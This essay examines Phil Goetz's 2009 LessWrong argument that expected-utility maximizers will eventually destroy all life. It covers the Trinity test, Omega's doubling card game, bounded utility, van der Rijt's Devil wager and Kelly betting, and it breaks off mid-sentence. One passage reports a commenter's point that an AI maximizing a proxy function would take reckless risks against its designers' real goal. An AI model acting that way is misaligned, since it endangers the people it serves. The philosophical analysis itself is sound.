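# Phil Goetz's "Exterminating Life Is Rational" and the case against maximizing expected utility

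## What Goetz argued in 2009

Phil Goetz posted "Exterminating Life Is Rational" in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. The essay is about expected utility theory, the standard account in economics of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. Goetz argued that agents who follow the theory will keep accepting small risks of destroying all life because each risk brings them some benefit, and that one of those risks will eventually come true. In his account, extinction results from many decisions that were each sensible for the people who made them, without anyone deciding to exterminate life.

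The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a patient can take a drug that gives ten more years of life for certain, or have an operation that gives thirty years with probability one half and is otherwise fatal. If utility is the number of years, the operation has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 = 15 and the drug has 10, so a patient who maximizes expected utility chooses the operation. But utility can differ from value, which is how good an outcome is regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. Even if value is proportional to years of life, utility can be any increasing function of value. A patient whose utility is the square root of the number of years maximizes expected utility by taking the drug instead, since it has an expected utility of about 3.2, compared with about 2.7 for the operation.

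John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility scale whose expected value the agent's choices maximize. To find the patient's scale, we can set death at 0 and thirty years of life at 100, and find the chance of success that would make the operation exactly as attractive as the drug. If that chance is 60%, ten years have a utility of 60. The zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature, so phrases like "1% more utility", on which Goetz's argument relies heavily, mean nothing until someone has fixed the zero.

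Goetz wavered between arguing against expected-utility maximization by deriving an unacceptable consequence from it (a reductio) and making a forecast about technology. Some of the disagreement in the comments comes from readers who took the essay as only one of the two.

### From the Trinity test to a date for extinction

Goetz's model case is Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Physicists had wondered whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. Ed Regis reports in his popular book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* that some of them put the odds at three in a million and exploded the bomb anyway. Goetz thought the decision was easy from their point of view. If the atmosphere ignited, each of them would lose perhaps thirty more years of life. They would lose the same thirty years if they died in the war,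 and a good deal if they were conquered, and both seemed far more likely than three in a million.

The three-in-a-million figure is poorly sourced. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* traces it to an interview that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. According to that interview, Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. The paper adds that it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. In their 1946 report on the question, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued from known physics that the reaction would cool faster than it could spread, though they closed by calling further work highly desirable. One of Goetz's readers still thought three in a million was much too low, arguing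 that scientists working with an entirely new technology should have allowed at least one chance in a thousand that their safety calculation contained a mistake.

Another reader pointed out that by July 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan was in no position to occupy the United States. The real alternative to the bomb was an invasion that might have killed several hundred thousand soldiers. Goetz accepted the correction and said it helped his argument, because it meant people had run the risk for a smaller benefit. A hypothetical war was enough for his argument, as long as perfectly rational agents in it would go ahead with the test.

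He then supposed that once a century some party to a conflict uses a technique with a probability p = 3/1,000,000 of ending life. Life meets its end in century n with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1), because it has to survive n − 1 trials and fail the next. Weighting each n by its probability and adding up gives

Σ n · p(1 − p)^(n−1) = 1/p ≈ 333,333 centuries,

or 100/p ≈ 33.3 million years. Goetz printed 33,777,000, a slip that changes nothing. A few very long runs pull this average up, and there is an even chance that life ends within 23 million years.

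That figure is not alarming, but Goetz shortened it by appealing to accelerating change. If important events come ever faster, so do dangerous decisions, and the 33 million years are then "subjective" years, which measure how much happens rather than calendar time. If one calendar year contains one subjective year at the start, and that ratio doubles every T years, then (T/ln 2)(2^(t/T) − 1) subjective years pass in t calendar years. Setting this equal to 33.3 million gives a t of about 1,800 calendar years when T is 100, and about 47 when T is 2. Goetz's own figures were 2,000 and 40. He took the two-year doubling from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and said he did not recommend it.

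The formula also shows that the three-in-a-million figure matters little once the acceleration is assumed. If every risk were a thousand times smaller, life would gain only ten more doublings, which is a thousand years on the slow assumption and twenty on the fast one. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that the doubling continues. A commenter objected that it cannot, any more than rats can multiply for ever on a pile of grain. Goetz needs about eighteen doublings in the slow case and twenty-three in the fast one. Computer chips have gone through more doublings than that, so the count is not absurd in itself. But Goetz's argument requires repeated doubling of the rate at which a whole civilisation risks its existence, and he gave no evidence about that rate.

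### One per cent for one per cent

Goetz thought that desires were enough to make the argument work without war, because people accept some risk of catastrophe for quite ordinary benefits. They accept a chance that climate change will bring down much of civilisation in return for a better life now. They let physicists go on working, although he put the chance that some physicist finds a way to reduce the Earth to powder within a century closer to one in ten than one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was another example. Its safety group had put the risk of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 10^31. Goetz replied that nobody can justify a number that small, because a scientific paper has at least a one-in-ten chance of containing an unnoticed arithmetical error. He settled on something like one in a million. The chance of error is a good reason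 to distrust the stated odds, but it doesn't justify his own estimate, since a flawed proof of safety can still have a true conclusion.

Goetz's examples rest on a general rule that a lasting 1% improvement in an agent's utility is "exactly balanced by a 1% chance of destroying the Universe." If the agent's present utility is 1 and destruction has utility 0, a maximizer accepts a proportional gain g at risk r when (1 − r)(1 + g) is greater than 1, or when r is less than g/(1 + g). For a 1% gain the break-even risk is 0.990%, so the 0.999% risk that Goetz said a maximizer has to accept is slightly too high.

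A bigger difficulty is that, with the utility of destruction set at zero, "a 1% gain in utility" is by definition a gain for which the agent would run a risk of destruction of just under 1%. If someone would refuse that risk for a particular gain, the gain is worth less than 1% to them, and their refusal doesn't refute the theory. Goetz made this point himself, and warned readers against picturing 1% more pleasure. But it also weakens his own argument, because the rule doesn't determine whether smaller iPods and better video-game graphics (his examples) amount to a hundredth, a millionth or a trillionth of everything an agent cares about. He simply asserted that the collider would probably improve our lives by more than one part in a million.

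He also noted an exception, in which an agent gives the state after destruction a negative utility. If that utility is −9, on a scale where the present is 1, the break-even risk for the same 1% gain drops to about 0.1%. Goetz found this assignment difficult to justify but worth exploring, though he did not pursue it further.

### The escapes

Goetz went looking for ways in which rational agents might avoid this end, and rejected each one he found.

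The most obvious way to avoid extermination is to spread into space faster than destruction can follow. Goetz answered that weapons may become more powerful as the territory grows, perhaps enough to make the Sun explode or release the energy of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy. Disasters can also travel, as a plague does, or provoke retaliation elsewhere. His main reply was that subjective time may speed up exponentially while travel can go no faster than light. Commenters objected that larger black holes are colder, and that the one at the centre of the galaxy is in no danger of exploding. One of them asked for a list of things that could kill a civilisation spread over many galaxies and got almost no answers. Such lists now exist. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* includes self-replicating machines that move at close to the speed of light and hunt down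 life wherever they detect it. The philosopher Toby Ord has added that settlement can multiply a danger as well as dilute it. If a physics disaster that started anywhere would spread everywhere, 100 billion settled systems would together run as much of that risk in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. All of this remains speculative, but it supports Goetz's doubts about escaping into space better than his black hole example did. In the thread, he allowed that life "might make it in time."

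Technology might settle into a state where defence always wins, but Goetz said that "safe" would have to mean a risk below one in a million per century, and that he knew of no defence with so low a failure rate. A reader pointed out that the defence need not be that reliable. If each century brings a three-in-a-million danger, a defence that fails one time in three already cuts the risk to one in a million. Goetz replied with a different model, in which each century brings one attack that is certain to end life unless someone stops it. He guessed from the contest between spammers and spam filters that defenders might stop half of these attacks. On those numbers life lasts two centuries on average, compared with 33 million years in the earlier forecast, and the reader called the assumption excessive, "to put it mildly." Someone else cited the four billion years for which life has avoided extinction.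 That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if life had died out, and because there was no technology for most of that time.

Goetz argued that ending conflict would not remove the danger, because desires alone are enough to create it. He also doubted that conflict would end, since people had expected lasting peace just before the First World War and evolution favours those who fight over those who avoid fighting. A commenter replied that war destroys capital, so peaceful regions get richer and stronger. Another answered that an aggressor stands to gain more when everyone else is more peaceable. They eventually agreed that unconditional pacifists invite attack, but people who keep peace with each other and unite against anyone who breaks it do not.

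Goetz argued that altruism does not solve the problem either, because an agent who counts everyone's death will also count everyone's gains, and everyone gets the iPods. This argument works only if the gains last as long as the people do. Suppose that a benefit makes one generation's lives 1% better and that a thousand equal generations are at stake. The benefit is then worth one part in 100,000 of the total, so it justifies at most a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing them all. Goetz said elsewhere in the essay that benefits tend to grow over time, as the discovery of gravity has helped later centuries more than its own. That may well be true of basic science, but it probably isn't true of video-game graphics.

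He also doubted that such altruists exist. Even the most moral people, he wrote, leave benefits to others, and especially to future people, out of their utility functions. He later marked that sentence as something he had changed his mind about. His other argument, that selfish agents would out-compete unselfish ones, led to a long exchange about what he meant by "selfish". He meant any agent that pursues its own utility function, even one whose strongest wish is to help strangers. By that definition every rational agent is selfish, so there are no unselfish ones to out-compete, and the argument doesn't show whether agents will care for future generations. Goetz conceded that the word was redundant and that his argument "was not very clear."

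Longer lives seemed to him a more promising escape. People who expect to live for a million years have more to lose, but they also have longer to enjoy each benefit, so lifespan cancels out of the comparison. He thought this escape failed because of time discounting, the practice of giving a benefit less weight the further off it is. In 2011 he developed the idea in a post called "Rationalists don't care about the future". It describes a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light and draws utility in proportion to the number of stars it has reached, while the weight of future utility halves every ten years. The number of stars grows roughly with the square of the time, but the discount grows exponentially and eventually outweighs it. Goetz reported that everything after the first ten years makes up 3.3% of the total, but by his own integral that is the share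 of the first ten years, and the later years make up 96.7%. The argument still holds over a longer horizon, since all the time after the first century adds only about 3%. He concluded that an agent of this sort would barely register the extinction of all life in the universe, and that we might not want to hand the universe over to one.

But expected utility theory doesn't require discounting. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions constrain preferences between gambles, and an agent can satisfy them while caring about the year one million as much as about tomorrow. Goetz dismissed the advice to stop discounting as vacuous, because he believed that real agents do discount and that uncertainty about remote effects would force them to anyway. Uncertainty is a good reason to give little weight to most distant consequences, but it is a weak reason to discount extinction, because extinction's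 effect on the year one million is highly predictable.

The last escape was a "singleton", a single agency with power over the whole world. Goetz declined to analyse it. He expected so little good from a singleton that he almost preferred 34 million years of enjoyment followed by extinction.

### When extinction is certain

The word "inevitably" in Goetz's thesis depends on mathematics that he did not spell out. If the risk of extinction in century n is p_n, the chance of surviving N centuries is the product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N). If the risk is constant, however small, this product shrinks towards zero and extinction is certain in the long run. If the risk falls, the outcome depends on how fast it falls. As long as no single century brings certain extinction, life has a positive chance of surviving for ever if and only if the risks add up to a finite sum. If the risk starts at three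 in a million and halves every century, the sum is six in a million, and life has a better than 99.999% chance of never ending. If instead the risk in century n is three in a million divided by n, the sum grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain. Even so, the chance of extinction within the first million centuries is only about 4 in 100,000.

Some of the best objections in the thread concern that sum. There may be only finitely many technologies that could end life, because there is only so much physics to discover. If each of them also stopped being a threat once defences matured, the sum would be finite. The argument for inevitable doom works only if this possibility is ruled out, and Goetz did not claim to have done so. "I'm not pretending this is an airtight case," he wrote. One participant took the thesis to be only that rationality might doom civilisation, as far as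 anyone knows.

Refusing a gamble can also be risky. One commenter accused Goetz of omission bias, the habit of judging harm from inaction more leniently than harm from action. Another observed that a world run by the Nazis would have built its own nuclear weapons, and perhaps plagues, so a three-in-a-million gamble to prevent that world could have lowered the total chance of extinction. In such cases, an agent who cares only about the survival of life should take the gamble, so the number of gambles taken is a poor measure of how much danger maximizing adds.

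### Self-interest or maximizing

The essay makes two separate complaints. The first is that self-interested people take risks when they bear only a small part of the loss. Maximizing expected utility is the second problem, because it would lead an agent to keep accepting the risk even if it bore the entire loss. Goetz touched on the difference near the end, where he expected externalities (harms that fall on people other than the decision-maker) to raise the danger above the level that rational agents would choose. But he mostly used examples of one problem as evidence for the other.

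Trinity is a case of self-interest, since Goetz's calculation counts only the decision-makers' own thirty years. Counting other people's lives can change the conclusion. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than an invasion of Japan might have caused. Including future generations a hundred times as numerous raises the figure to about 700,000, which is probably more than the invasion. The remedy for decisions like this is to make the people who take them accountable for the whole loss, by law, treaty or conscience, which is consistent with expected utility theory. A singleton that cared about everyone would also take the whole loss into account.

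None of this would stop an agent that already counts everything and maximizes anyway. But if the agent can safely refuse bargains, there is a limit to the risk it will accept. It takes a bargain only if the product of its survival chance and its utility doesn't fall, so its chance of surviving a whole series of bargains is never less than its starting utility divided by its final utility. It would accept a 1% chance of survival, for example, only if its utility would rise at least a hundredfold. (The Trinity version has no such limit, because each century's decision-makers start again with their own thirty years and need be no better off than the last.) Whether anyone should want a hundredfold gain with a 1% chance of survival is a question about maximizing alone. Goetz took it up in a comment under the essay, using a card game instead of bombs and galaxies.

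## The card game and what it is meant to refute

In Goetz's game, you meet Omega, a stock character on LessWrong who is immensely powerful and always tells the truth. Omega has an infinitely large deck. Half of the cards carry a star, a tenth carry a skull, and the rest do nothing. Each time you draw a star, Omega doubles your utility for the rest of your life, but if you draw a skull, Omega kills you. You may draw as often as you like, and Goetz asked how many cards you would take.

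He thought you would go on until you died, "unless you are not maximizing expected utility." He added that his whole essay might come down to the possibility that maximizing expected utility is a mistake. Written out as a reductio, the argument is:

1. An agent that maximizes expected utility accepts every draw.
2. An agent that accepts every draw dies.
3. A rule that leads an agent to its death like this, when it could have stopped at any time, is the wrong rule to follow.

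It follows that maximizing expected utility is wrong. Unlike the Trinity physicists, the card player bears the whole loss, so we can't blame the outcome on self-interest.

### Utility and survival

If death has a utility of 0 and your present utility is 1, one draw has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4, compared with 1 for stopping. A star doubles whatever utility you have, so each later draw also has 1.4 times the expected utility of stopping. If you plan to draw n cards and then stop, your expected utility is 1.4^n and your chance of surviving is 0.9^n.

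| Cards drawn | Expected utility | Chance of being alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 35% |
| 50 | 20 million | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4 × 10^14 | 0.0027% |

A few very lucky runs account for nearly all of the expected utility. With a hundred draws, about 98% of it comes from runs with at least 62 stars and no skull, and the chance of such a run is about three in a million.

Some readers tried to change the answer by giving death a utility below 0, including one who imagined utility plunging at the sight of the skull. But the zero point is a convention, and Nesov restated the game so that a win multiplies the gap between your utility and the utility of death. If death is at −10,000 and you are at 1, the gap is 10,001, and a star has to raise your utility to 10,002 to double it. That takes a much better prize, but the case for drawing is the same. Another commenter gave death a utility of minus infinity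 and refused to draw, but then had to round tiny probabilities down to zero to go outdoors despite the risk of meteors.

The maximizer keeps playing because each star doubles its utility. If a star instead added one unit, a draw at utility u would be worth 0.5(u + 1) + 0.4u = 0.9u + 0.5, which is more than u only while u is below 5. A maximizer that starts at 1 would therefore stop after collecting four stars. Its chance of surviving that long is (5/6)^4, or 48%, because one in six of the cards that change anything is a skull. With this deck, a draw raises expected utility only if a star increases utility by more than 20%. At five units, one more unit is an increase of exactly 20%, while a star in Goetz's version always gives an increase of 100%.

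### Real choices under a risk of extinction

Psychologists have run an experiment that resembles the additive game. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose 100 times between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery paid a penny half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying ten pence, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing, and a 5% chance of "extinction". In the Keep variant, extinction stopped participants from earning any more. In the Lose variant, it also wiped out what they had already earned. The researchers told participants all the odds and paid them their winnings.

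In the Keep variant, someone who maximizes expected money plays safe for the first 56 trials and takes the risky lottery in the remaining 44, because extinction forfeits fewer trials late in the game. Only 10% of people who followed this policy would survive to the end. In the Lose variant, the best policy is to gamble early, when there is little to lose, and grow more cautious as winnings build up. On the last trial, for instance, the risky lottery is worth taking only for someone with less than 85 pence. About 67% of people who followed this policy would survive.

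After excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks, Maier and colleagues had 157 participants, 90 in the Keep variant and 67 in the Lose variant. They estimate that at trial 50, participants chose the risky lottery 47% of the time in the Keep variant and 10% in the Lose variant. In the Keep variant, 23% survived, significantly more than the 10% who would have survived under the best policy, so participants were too cautious to maximize their expected winnings. In the Lose variant, 57% survived, which is not significantly different from the 67% who would have survived under the best policy.

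Later studies using the same task have found more specific mistakes. *Decision making under extinction risk* reports from three experiments that people choose fairly good strategies overall but chase losses and neglect the future earnings they would lose to extinction. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants could pay two pence to halve the extinction risk in a trial, and they spent too much on reducing the small risks.

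We can't infer from this how people would answer Omega, since the stakes were pennies and never doubled. But the Keep variant shows that a maximizer can face near-certain ruin without any doubling. Nine in ten perfect maximizers go extinct in that variant because they have so little left to lose towards the end. Goetz's Trinity physicists were in a similar position.

### A deck that never runs out

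If Omega offers a fixed number of draws, the maximizer's best plan is to take them all. Nesov suggested a deck of a trillion cards to anyone who wanted to blame the paradox on infinity. With Goetz's odds, the chance of surviving a trillion draws is a decimal point followed by nearly 46 billion zeros before the first nonzero digit. Death is almost certain, which is enough for the reductio.

With an endless deck, no plan is best, so it is no longer clear what a maximizer should do. Stopping after n + 1 draws always has a higher expected utility than stopping after n. But a player who never stops will draw a skull with probability 1, so never stopping has an expected utility of 0, which is worse than any plan to stop and worse than not playing.

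Expected utility grows without limit as you plan more draws, but the plan of playing for ever has an expected utility of 0. If X_n is your utility after n draws, its expectation is 1.4^n. In an endless run of cards, however, a skull turns up at some point with probability 1, and X_n is 0 from then on. The limit of X_n is therefore 0 with probability 1, and the expectation of that limit is also 0. The expectations keep growing because an ever smaller set of lucky runs carries an ever larger prize, but the probability of such a run falls to zero in the limit. If X_n had a ceiling, the limit of the expectations would equal the expectation of the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had written about a similar failure in *Trust in Bayes*, where the combined expectation of an endless series of bets approaches a gain of half a dollar, although taking them all loses a dollar.

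One commenter argued that drawing forever has infinite expected utility, because it is logically possible never to draw a skull. But the probability of that is zero, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't allow infinite utilities. A participant in *Triple or nothing paradox*, a later LessWrong discussion of a very similar bet, pointed out that the theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. An endless game has infinitely many, so the theorem alone is no reason to maximize expected utility in such a game.

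Wei Dai, another participant in the original thread, asked Nesov what Yudkowsky should do if Omega rewarded him with extra years of life and his utility grew without limit as his life got longer. To maximize expected utility, he would have to keep drawing, even though he would almost surely not live to enjoy the years. Nesov replied that it is "a fallacy to follow an incremental argument to infinity." His example was an infinite row of digits whose value is the number of 1s if it consists of a finite number of 1s followed by 2s forever, and zero otherwise. Adding another 1 to the 1s at the start of such a row always increases its value, but a row of only 1s is worth nothing.

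Wei Dai found this reasonable and asked what Yudkowsky should do, since there is always a better time to stop. Nesov suggested choosing between computer programs. Only finitely many fit into the memory of the machine that starts the game, so there is a best one, which draws for as long as it can and then stops to enjoy life. This gives an answer, but it depends on the size of the memory, which has nothing to do with what Yudkowsky wants.

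Someone objected that the player never has to choose a plan for all time, because they decide again with every card. The difference between choosing a whole plan and making each choice separately matters a great deal in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), a philosophy paper that a commenter recommended. In one of its examples, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which she cares about more than any amount of apple. Taking any given piece gets her more apple, whatever she does about the others. If she acts on that reasoning each time, she takes them all and loses the Garden.

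Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve decides about the whole apple at once, rationality does not require her to take every piece. She can take some very large number, though no number is best. The same is true if she decides piece by piece but can bind herself in advance, for example to take only the first million. If she can't bind herself, and believes that what she does now has no effect on what she does later, then rationality requires her to take each piece, and she loses the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this result, writing that such people suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." Meacham rejected that defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), arguing that a disaster can count against a decision theory even if it happens only to people who can't bind themselves.

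If stopping is final, the endless card game is stranger than the apple. A maximizer who expects never to stop should stop now, because any positive utility is better than certain death. But one who expects to stop after the next card should draw that card. Any prediction such an agent makes about its own later choices is inconsistent with maximizing at every step. So the claim that a maximizer accepts every draw holds in the endless game only for an agent that treats each card as the last. A commenter in a later discussion reasonably asked why anyone would ignore whether they were going to play again.

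Committing in advance to a stopping point doesn't help much here. A player who commits to stopping after 1,000 draws avoids certain death but has about a 2 in 10^46 chance of surviving. Meacham suggests that when no act is best, decision theory should permit any act whose expected utility is above some very large number. If that number is 10^14, it would permit stopping after 96 draws, when the player has a 0.004% chance of being alive. The finite game is therefore the better argument against maximizing, because it has a best plan, which is still to draw every card.

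### What a star doubles

Commenters also argued at length about what Omega is offering to double. If it is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, with death at 0, then doubling it means giving you something so good that you would accept an even chance of death to get it. Omega offers you this prize at much better odds, with five stars to every skull, so you accept by the definition of "double". One commenter concluded that the game only poses the question of whether you should maximize expected utility if you should maximize expected utility. If no prize could persuade you to take an even chance of death, then Omega can't double your utility and can't honestly make the offer.

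The argument continued under a follow-up post, "Utilons vs. Hedons", named after LessWrong's terms for units of utility and pleasure. A commenter there replaced the skull with fifteen seconds of listening to someone scratch a chalkboard. If that counts as 0, your present situation as 1 and a win as 2, the calculation is the same as before. It is also the same if the skull means fifty years of torture for you and everyone you know. A worse skull requires a better prize for a win to count as 2, but the calculation doesn't show this.

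If a star doubles value or pleasure instead, the definition of utility no longer settles whether to draw. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't require you to keep drawing, because your utility can rise more slowly than value does. One commenter worked through a simpler deck, in which nine-tenths of the cards are stars and a tenth are skulls. The player's utility is the natural logarithm of (value + 1), and death has a value of 0. A player whose life starts with a value of 1 takes nine cards and stops, while one who starts at 1,000 refuses even the first. Another reader replied that Omega is then offering the wrong thing, and asked what happens if it doubles whatever the player maximizes. That brings back the first reading, in which the player accepts by definition.

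Psychohistorian, who wrote the post, doubted that anyone could be 2^60 times as happy as they are now. A reader replied that Omega could enlarge your mind to make room for the happiness. Someone else answered that if you don't regard the resulting creature as yourself, Omega has killed you anyway.

Nesov rejected the charge that the von Neumann–Morgenstern version is trivial. He compared expected-utility maximization to a tool with two settings, one for probabilities and one for utilities. In the card game, every combination of settings leads to drawing. If a person concludes after careful thought that drawing is wrong, no settings can produce that conclusion, so no utility function represents what that person wants. His critic answered that Omega's claim to have doubled someone's utility is already a claim about what that person wants after careful thought, and the two did not settle the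 disagreement.

The critic seems right to me about a single card, but Nesov's test has some force when applied to a long series. Someone might accept each of a hundred draws as it came but refuse the whole series if offered it in advance as one gamble. The probabilities and prizes are the same either way, so these preferences break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and no utility function can represent them. But someone who refuses the series because no prize could be worth a 99.997% chance of death is consistent. That person's utility has an upper limit, so at some point Omega will be unable to double it.

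One commenter drew a lesson for designers of AI and other maximizers. A designer may give a machine a function to maximize as a stand-in for some other goal. If the machine can always find a gamble that might double the function's value, it will take risks that make no sense given the original goal.

### Taking the cards

Nesov agreed that a maximizer should keep playing, but did not think this counted against maximizing. He said he would play as many times as Omega let him, knowing that his chance of dying would approach certainty. He argued that if Omega really can keep doubling his utility, the size of the prize makes up for the small chance of getting it.

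Wei Dai guessed that he would draw no more than ten cards, because he couldn't imagine anything worth a 99.9% chance of death. Yudkowsky proposed a prize in which every other sentient being would live and grow forever and all future unbearable suffering would be prevented. He said he would accept a 99.9% chance of his own death for a 0.1% chance of that prize "so fast that there'd be speed lines on my quarks," and was shocked that Wei Dai would not. Wei Dai said he would accept a 60% chance of death for the same prize, but he wouldn't value strangers as much as friends and relatives. He suggested that each additional person might matter 1% less than the one before, in which case even infinitely many people would together matter only 100 times as much as the first person.

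Yudkowsky's gamble is easier to defend than Goetz's game because if he loses, only he dies. Even if the prize were only to save a million people, a 0.001 chance of winning it would save a thousand lives on average and lose at most one, which many people would think admirable. In Goetz's game, drawing the skull destroys all life, including everyone an altruist hoped to help. Wei Dai then asked Yudkowsky a question closer to Goetz's problem. If he had already won his gamble, what could Omega offer him to make him draw another card?

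## Two replies: bounded utility and Kelly betting

Yudkowsky suggested that Omega could heal three more realities. That might tempt Yudkowsky, but it would add almost nothing to Wei Dai's utility. With Wei Dai's 1% discount for each additional person, a single healed reality already brings the total almost to its limit. Several commenters thought such a limit on utility was the way out of Goetz's game. Another reply was that a sensible maximizer looks beyond the next gamble and avoids staking everything on it.

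### How a ceiling ends the doublings

Wei Dai guessed that he would draw no more than ten cards, which fits a utility ceiling of about 1,000 if death is 0 and his present utility is 1. He would trade his present life for a 0.1% chance of a prize only if the prize had a utility above 1,000, and he couldn't imagine such a prize. Nine stars would raise his utility to 512, but a tenth would have to raise it to 1,024, above that ceiling. He wrote that Omega would have to say "I can't double your utility again" before he reached an eleventh card. With Goetz's odds, he would have a 19% chance of living to collect nine stars.

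Another commenter couldn't think of any prize that would justify drawing even one card. Since a star has to add more than 20% to justify a draw, that commenter's present life must already have at least five-sixths of the highest possible utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow utility to have a ceiling, so saying that utility can't go that high doesn't mean rejecting utility maximization, as one participant claimed. A reader gave the example U(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + x), which always rises as x rises but never reaches 1. Diminishing returns alone don't create a ceiling. Suppose your utility is the base-10 logarithm of (years of life + 1). Then 99 years have a utility of 2, 9,999 years have 4, and about 100 million years have 8. Omega has to offer vastly more years for each star, but it can always offer enough.

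Someone else asked how you would bound your utility, since any particular formula seems arbitrary. Someone replied in the thread that nobody was proposing to change anyone's utility function. Some people's preferences already have a ceiling, so their utility can't keep doubling, but people without a ceiling can't adopt one merely because the card game leads to an embarrassing conclusion.

### How much risk a ceiling allows

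Even people with a ceiling may accept a great deal of risk. Let U0 be the utility of death, U1 the utility of the status quo and Umax the ceiling. Suppose an agent faces a series of gambles, each of which either raises its utility from U_n to U_(n+1) or kills it. If the chance of surviving gamble n is s_n, the agent accepts when

s_n · U_(n+1) + (1 − s_n) · U0 ≥ U_n,

which is the same as

s_n ≥ (U_n − U0)/(U_(n+1) − U0).

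The chance of surviving the whole series is the product of the separate chances. When we multiply the fractions on the right, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. Since the final utility can't exceed Umax,

overall survival ≥ (U1 − U0)/(Umax − U0).

Someone feared that a bounded agent might accept a series of gambles in which its chance of survival shrank to zero. A commenter replied with this proof that no such series exists, though with the final fraction upside down. But if the three utilities are 0, 1 and 1,000, the agent may accept a 99.9% chance of death. The commenter acknowledged that such an agent keeps betting until it has a very low probability of reaching its maximum, "which bothers some people."

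So a ceiling rules out certain ruin but not near-certain ruin. How much it helps depends on how close the agent already is to the top. If the best possible outcome is only 1% better than the present, the agent will accept a total risk of about 1%. (An agent that close to its ceiling will also refuse slight risks for enormous benefits, which is a difficulty of its own.)

The limit doesn't apply to the Trinity version of Goetz's argument, where new people decide each time. If each of 1,000 generations accepts a total risk of 1%, life has a 0.004% chance of surviving them all.

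### The Devil's wager

Three years before Goetz's essay, the philosopher van der Rijt used a similar game to argue for bounded utility in *The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus* (2006). Homo Oeconomicus is the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. He always wants more wealth, though each extra pound adds less utility than the last, and having nothing gives him a utility of 0. The Devil offers him a gamble with a 99.9% chance of multiplying his wealth by 100 and a 0.1% chance of losing all of it. If Homo Oeconomicus ever becomes so rich that a hundredfold gain no longer justifies the risk, the Devil offers a larger multiple.

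The Devil may not need to change his original offer for a long time. If utility is the natural logarithm of (wealth + 1), the offer remains attractive until wealth reaches about £10^1998. If Homo Oeconomicus starts with £1, he must win 999 times in a row to get that far, and he has only a 37% chance of doing so.

Van der Rijt calls an agent "demonically susceptible" if the Devil can keep tempting it forever with bets that have some fixed chance p < 1 of winning. This means that for any wealth x the agent reaches, there is some wealth y for which p · U(y) > U(x). He proved that an agent is susceptible if and only if its utility is unbounded. If utility has no ceiling, the Devil can always offer a y with utility above U(x)/p. If it has a ceiling M, then once the agent's utility reaches pM, the next prize would need a utility above M, which is impossible. For example, if the chance of winning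 is 99.9%, the Devil can no longer tempt an agent whose utility is within 0.1% of its ceiling.

Economists often assume that people always want more. Van der Rijt pointed out that an agent with bounded utility can fit this assumption, because its utility can keep rising toward the ceiling without reaching it. The Devil could keep such an agent playing forever by making each round safer than the last, but ruin would then no longer be certain.

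The theorem is sound, but van der Rijt was wrong to claim that never stopping is the best plan for an unbounded agent. An agent that never stops loses everything with probability 1, so the plan's expected utility is 0, as it is in the endless card game. Homo Oeconomicus would therefore turn down the endless series if the Devil offered it as a single lottery. Van der Rijt started from an agent that plans to stop after t rounds, whose expected utility is p^t · U_t, where U_t is its utility if it wins every round. This value rises with t, and van der Rijt mistakenly took its limit as the expected utility of never stopping.

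The argument still works with a finite number of rounds. Suppose the Devil offers 10,000 rounds at the same odds and makes each prize just large enough to be worth the risk. Homo Oeconomicus maximizes expected utility by playing them all, which leaves a 0.0045% chance of avoiding ruin. The gain in expected utility can be arbitrarily small.

Commenters on Goetz's game cited another argument for a ceiling, by Peter de Blanc, which doesn't involve demonic offers. De Blanc considered an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, and whose utility depends on what it perceives. Short programs can describe enormous numbers, so some hypotheses involve utilities large enough to outweigh their small probabilities. If utility is unbounded (and de Blanc's technical conditions hold), the sum that defines expected utility doesn't converge. A simple example of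 this failure is a lottery that pays 2^n units of utility with probability 1/2^n for every positive whole number n. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

Even before Omega arrives, no action has a well-defined expected utility for an agent like de Blanc's. Nesov correctly replied that the theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that cares about how many paperclips exist, rather than how many it perceives. But such an agent still has to consider hypotheses under which its actions produce enormous numbers of paperclips, so it seems likely to face the same difficulty.

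### Looking beyond the next bet

One commenter accused Goetz of assuming that rational agents never think past their next decision. The commenter wrote that in real life it is "almost always possible to stake less than your entire utility." Holding something back reduces the risk of ruin, a loss that makes further gambles or gains impossible, so it should increase long-term expected utility.

Gamblers have a rule for how much to stake, called the Kelly criterion after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. If you win with probability p and gain b pounds for every pound staked, the rule is to stake the fraction

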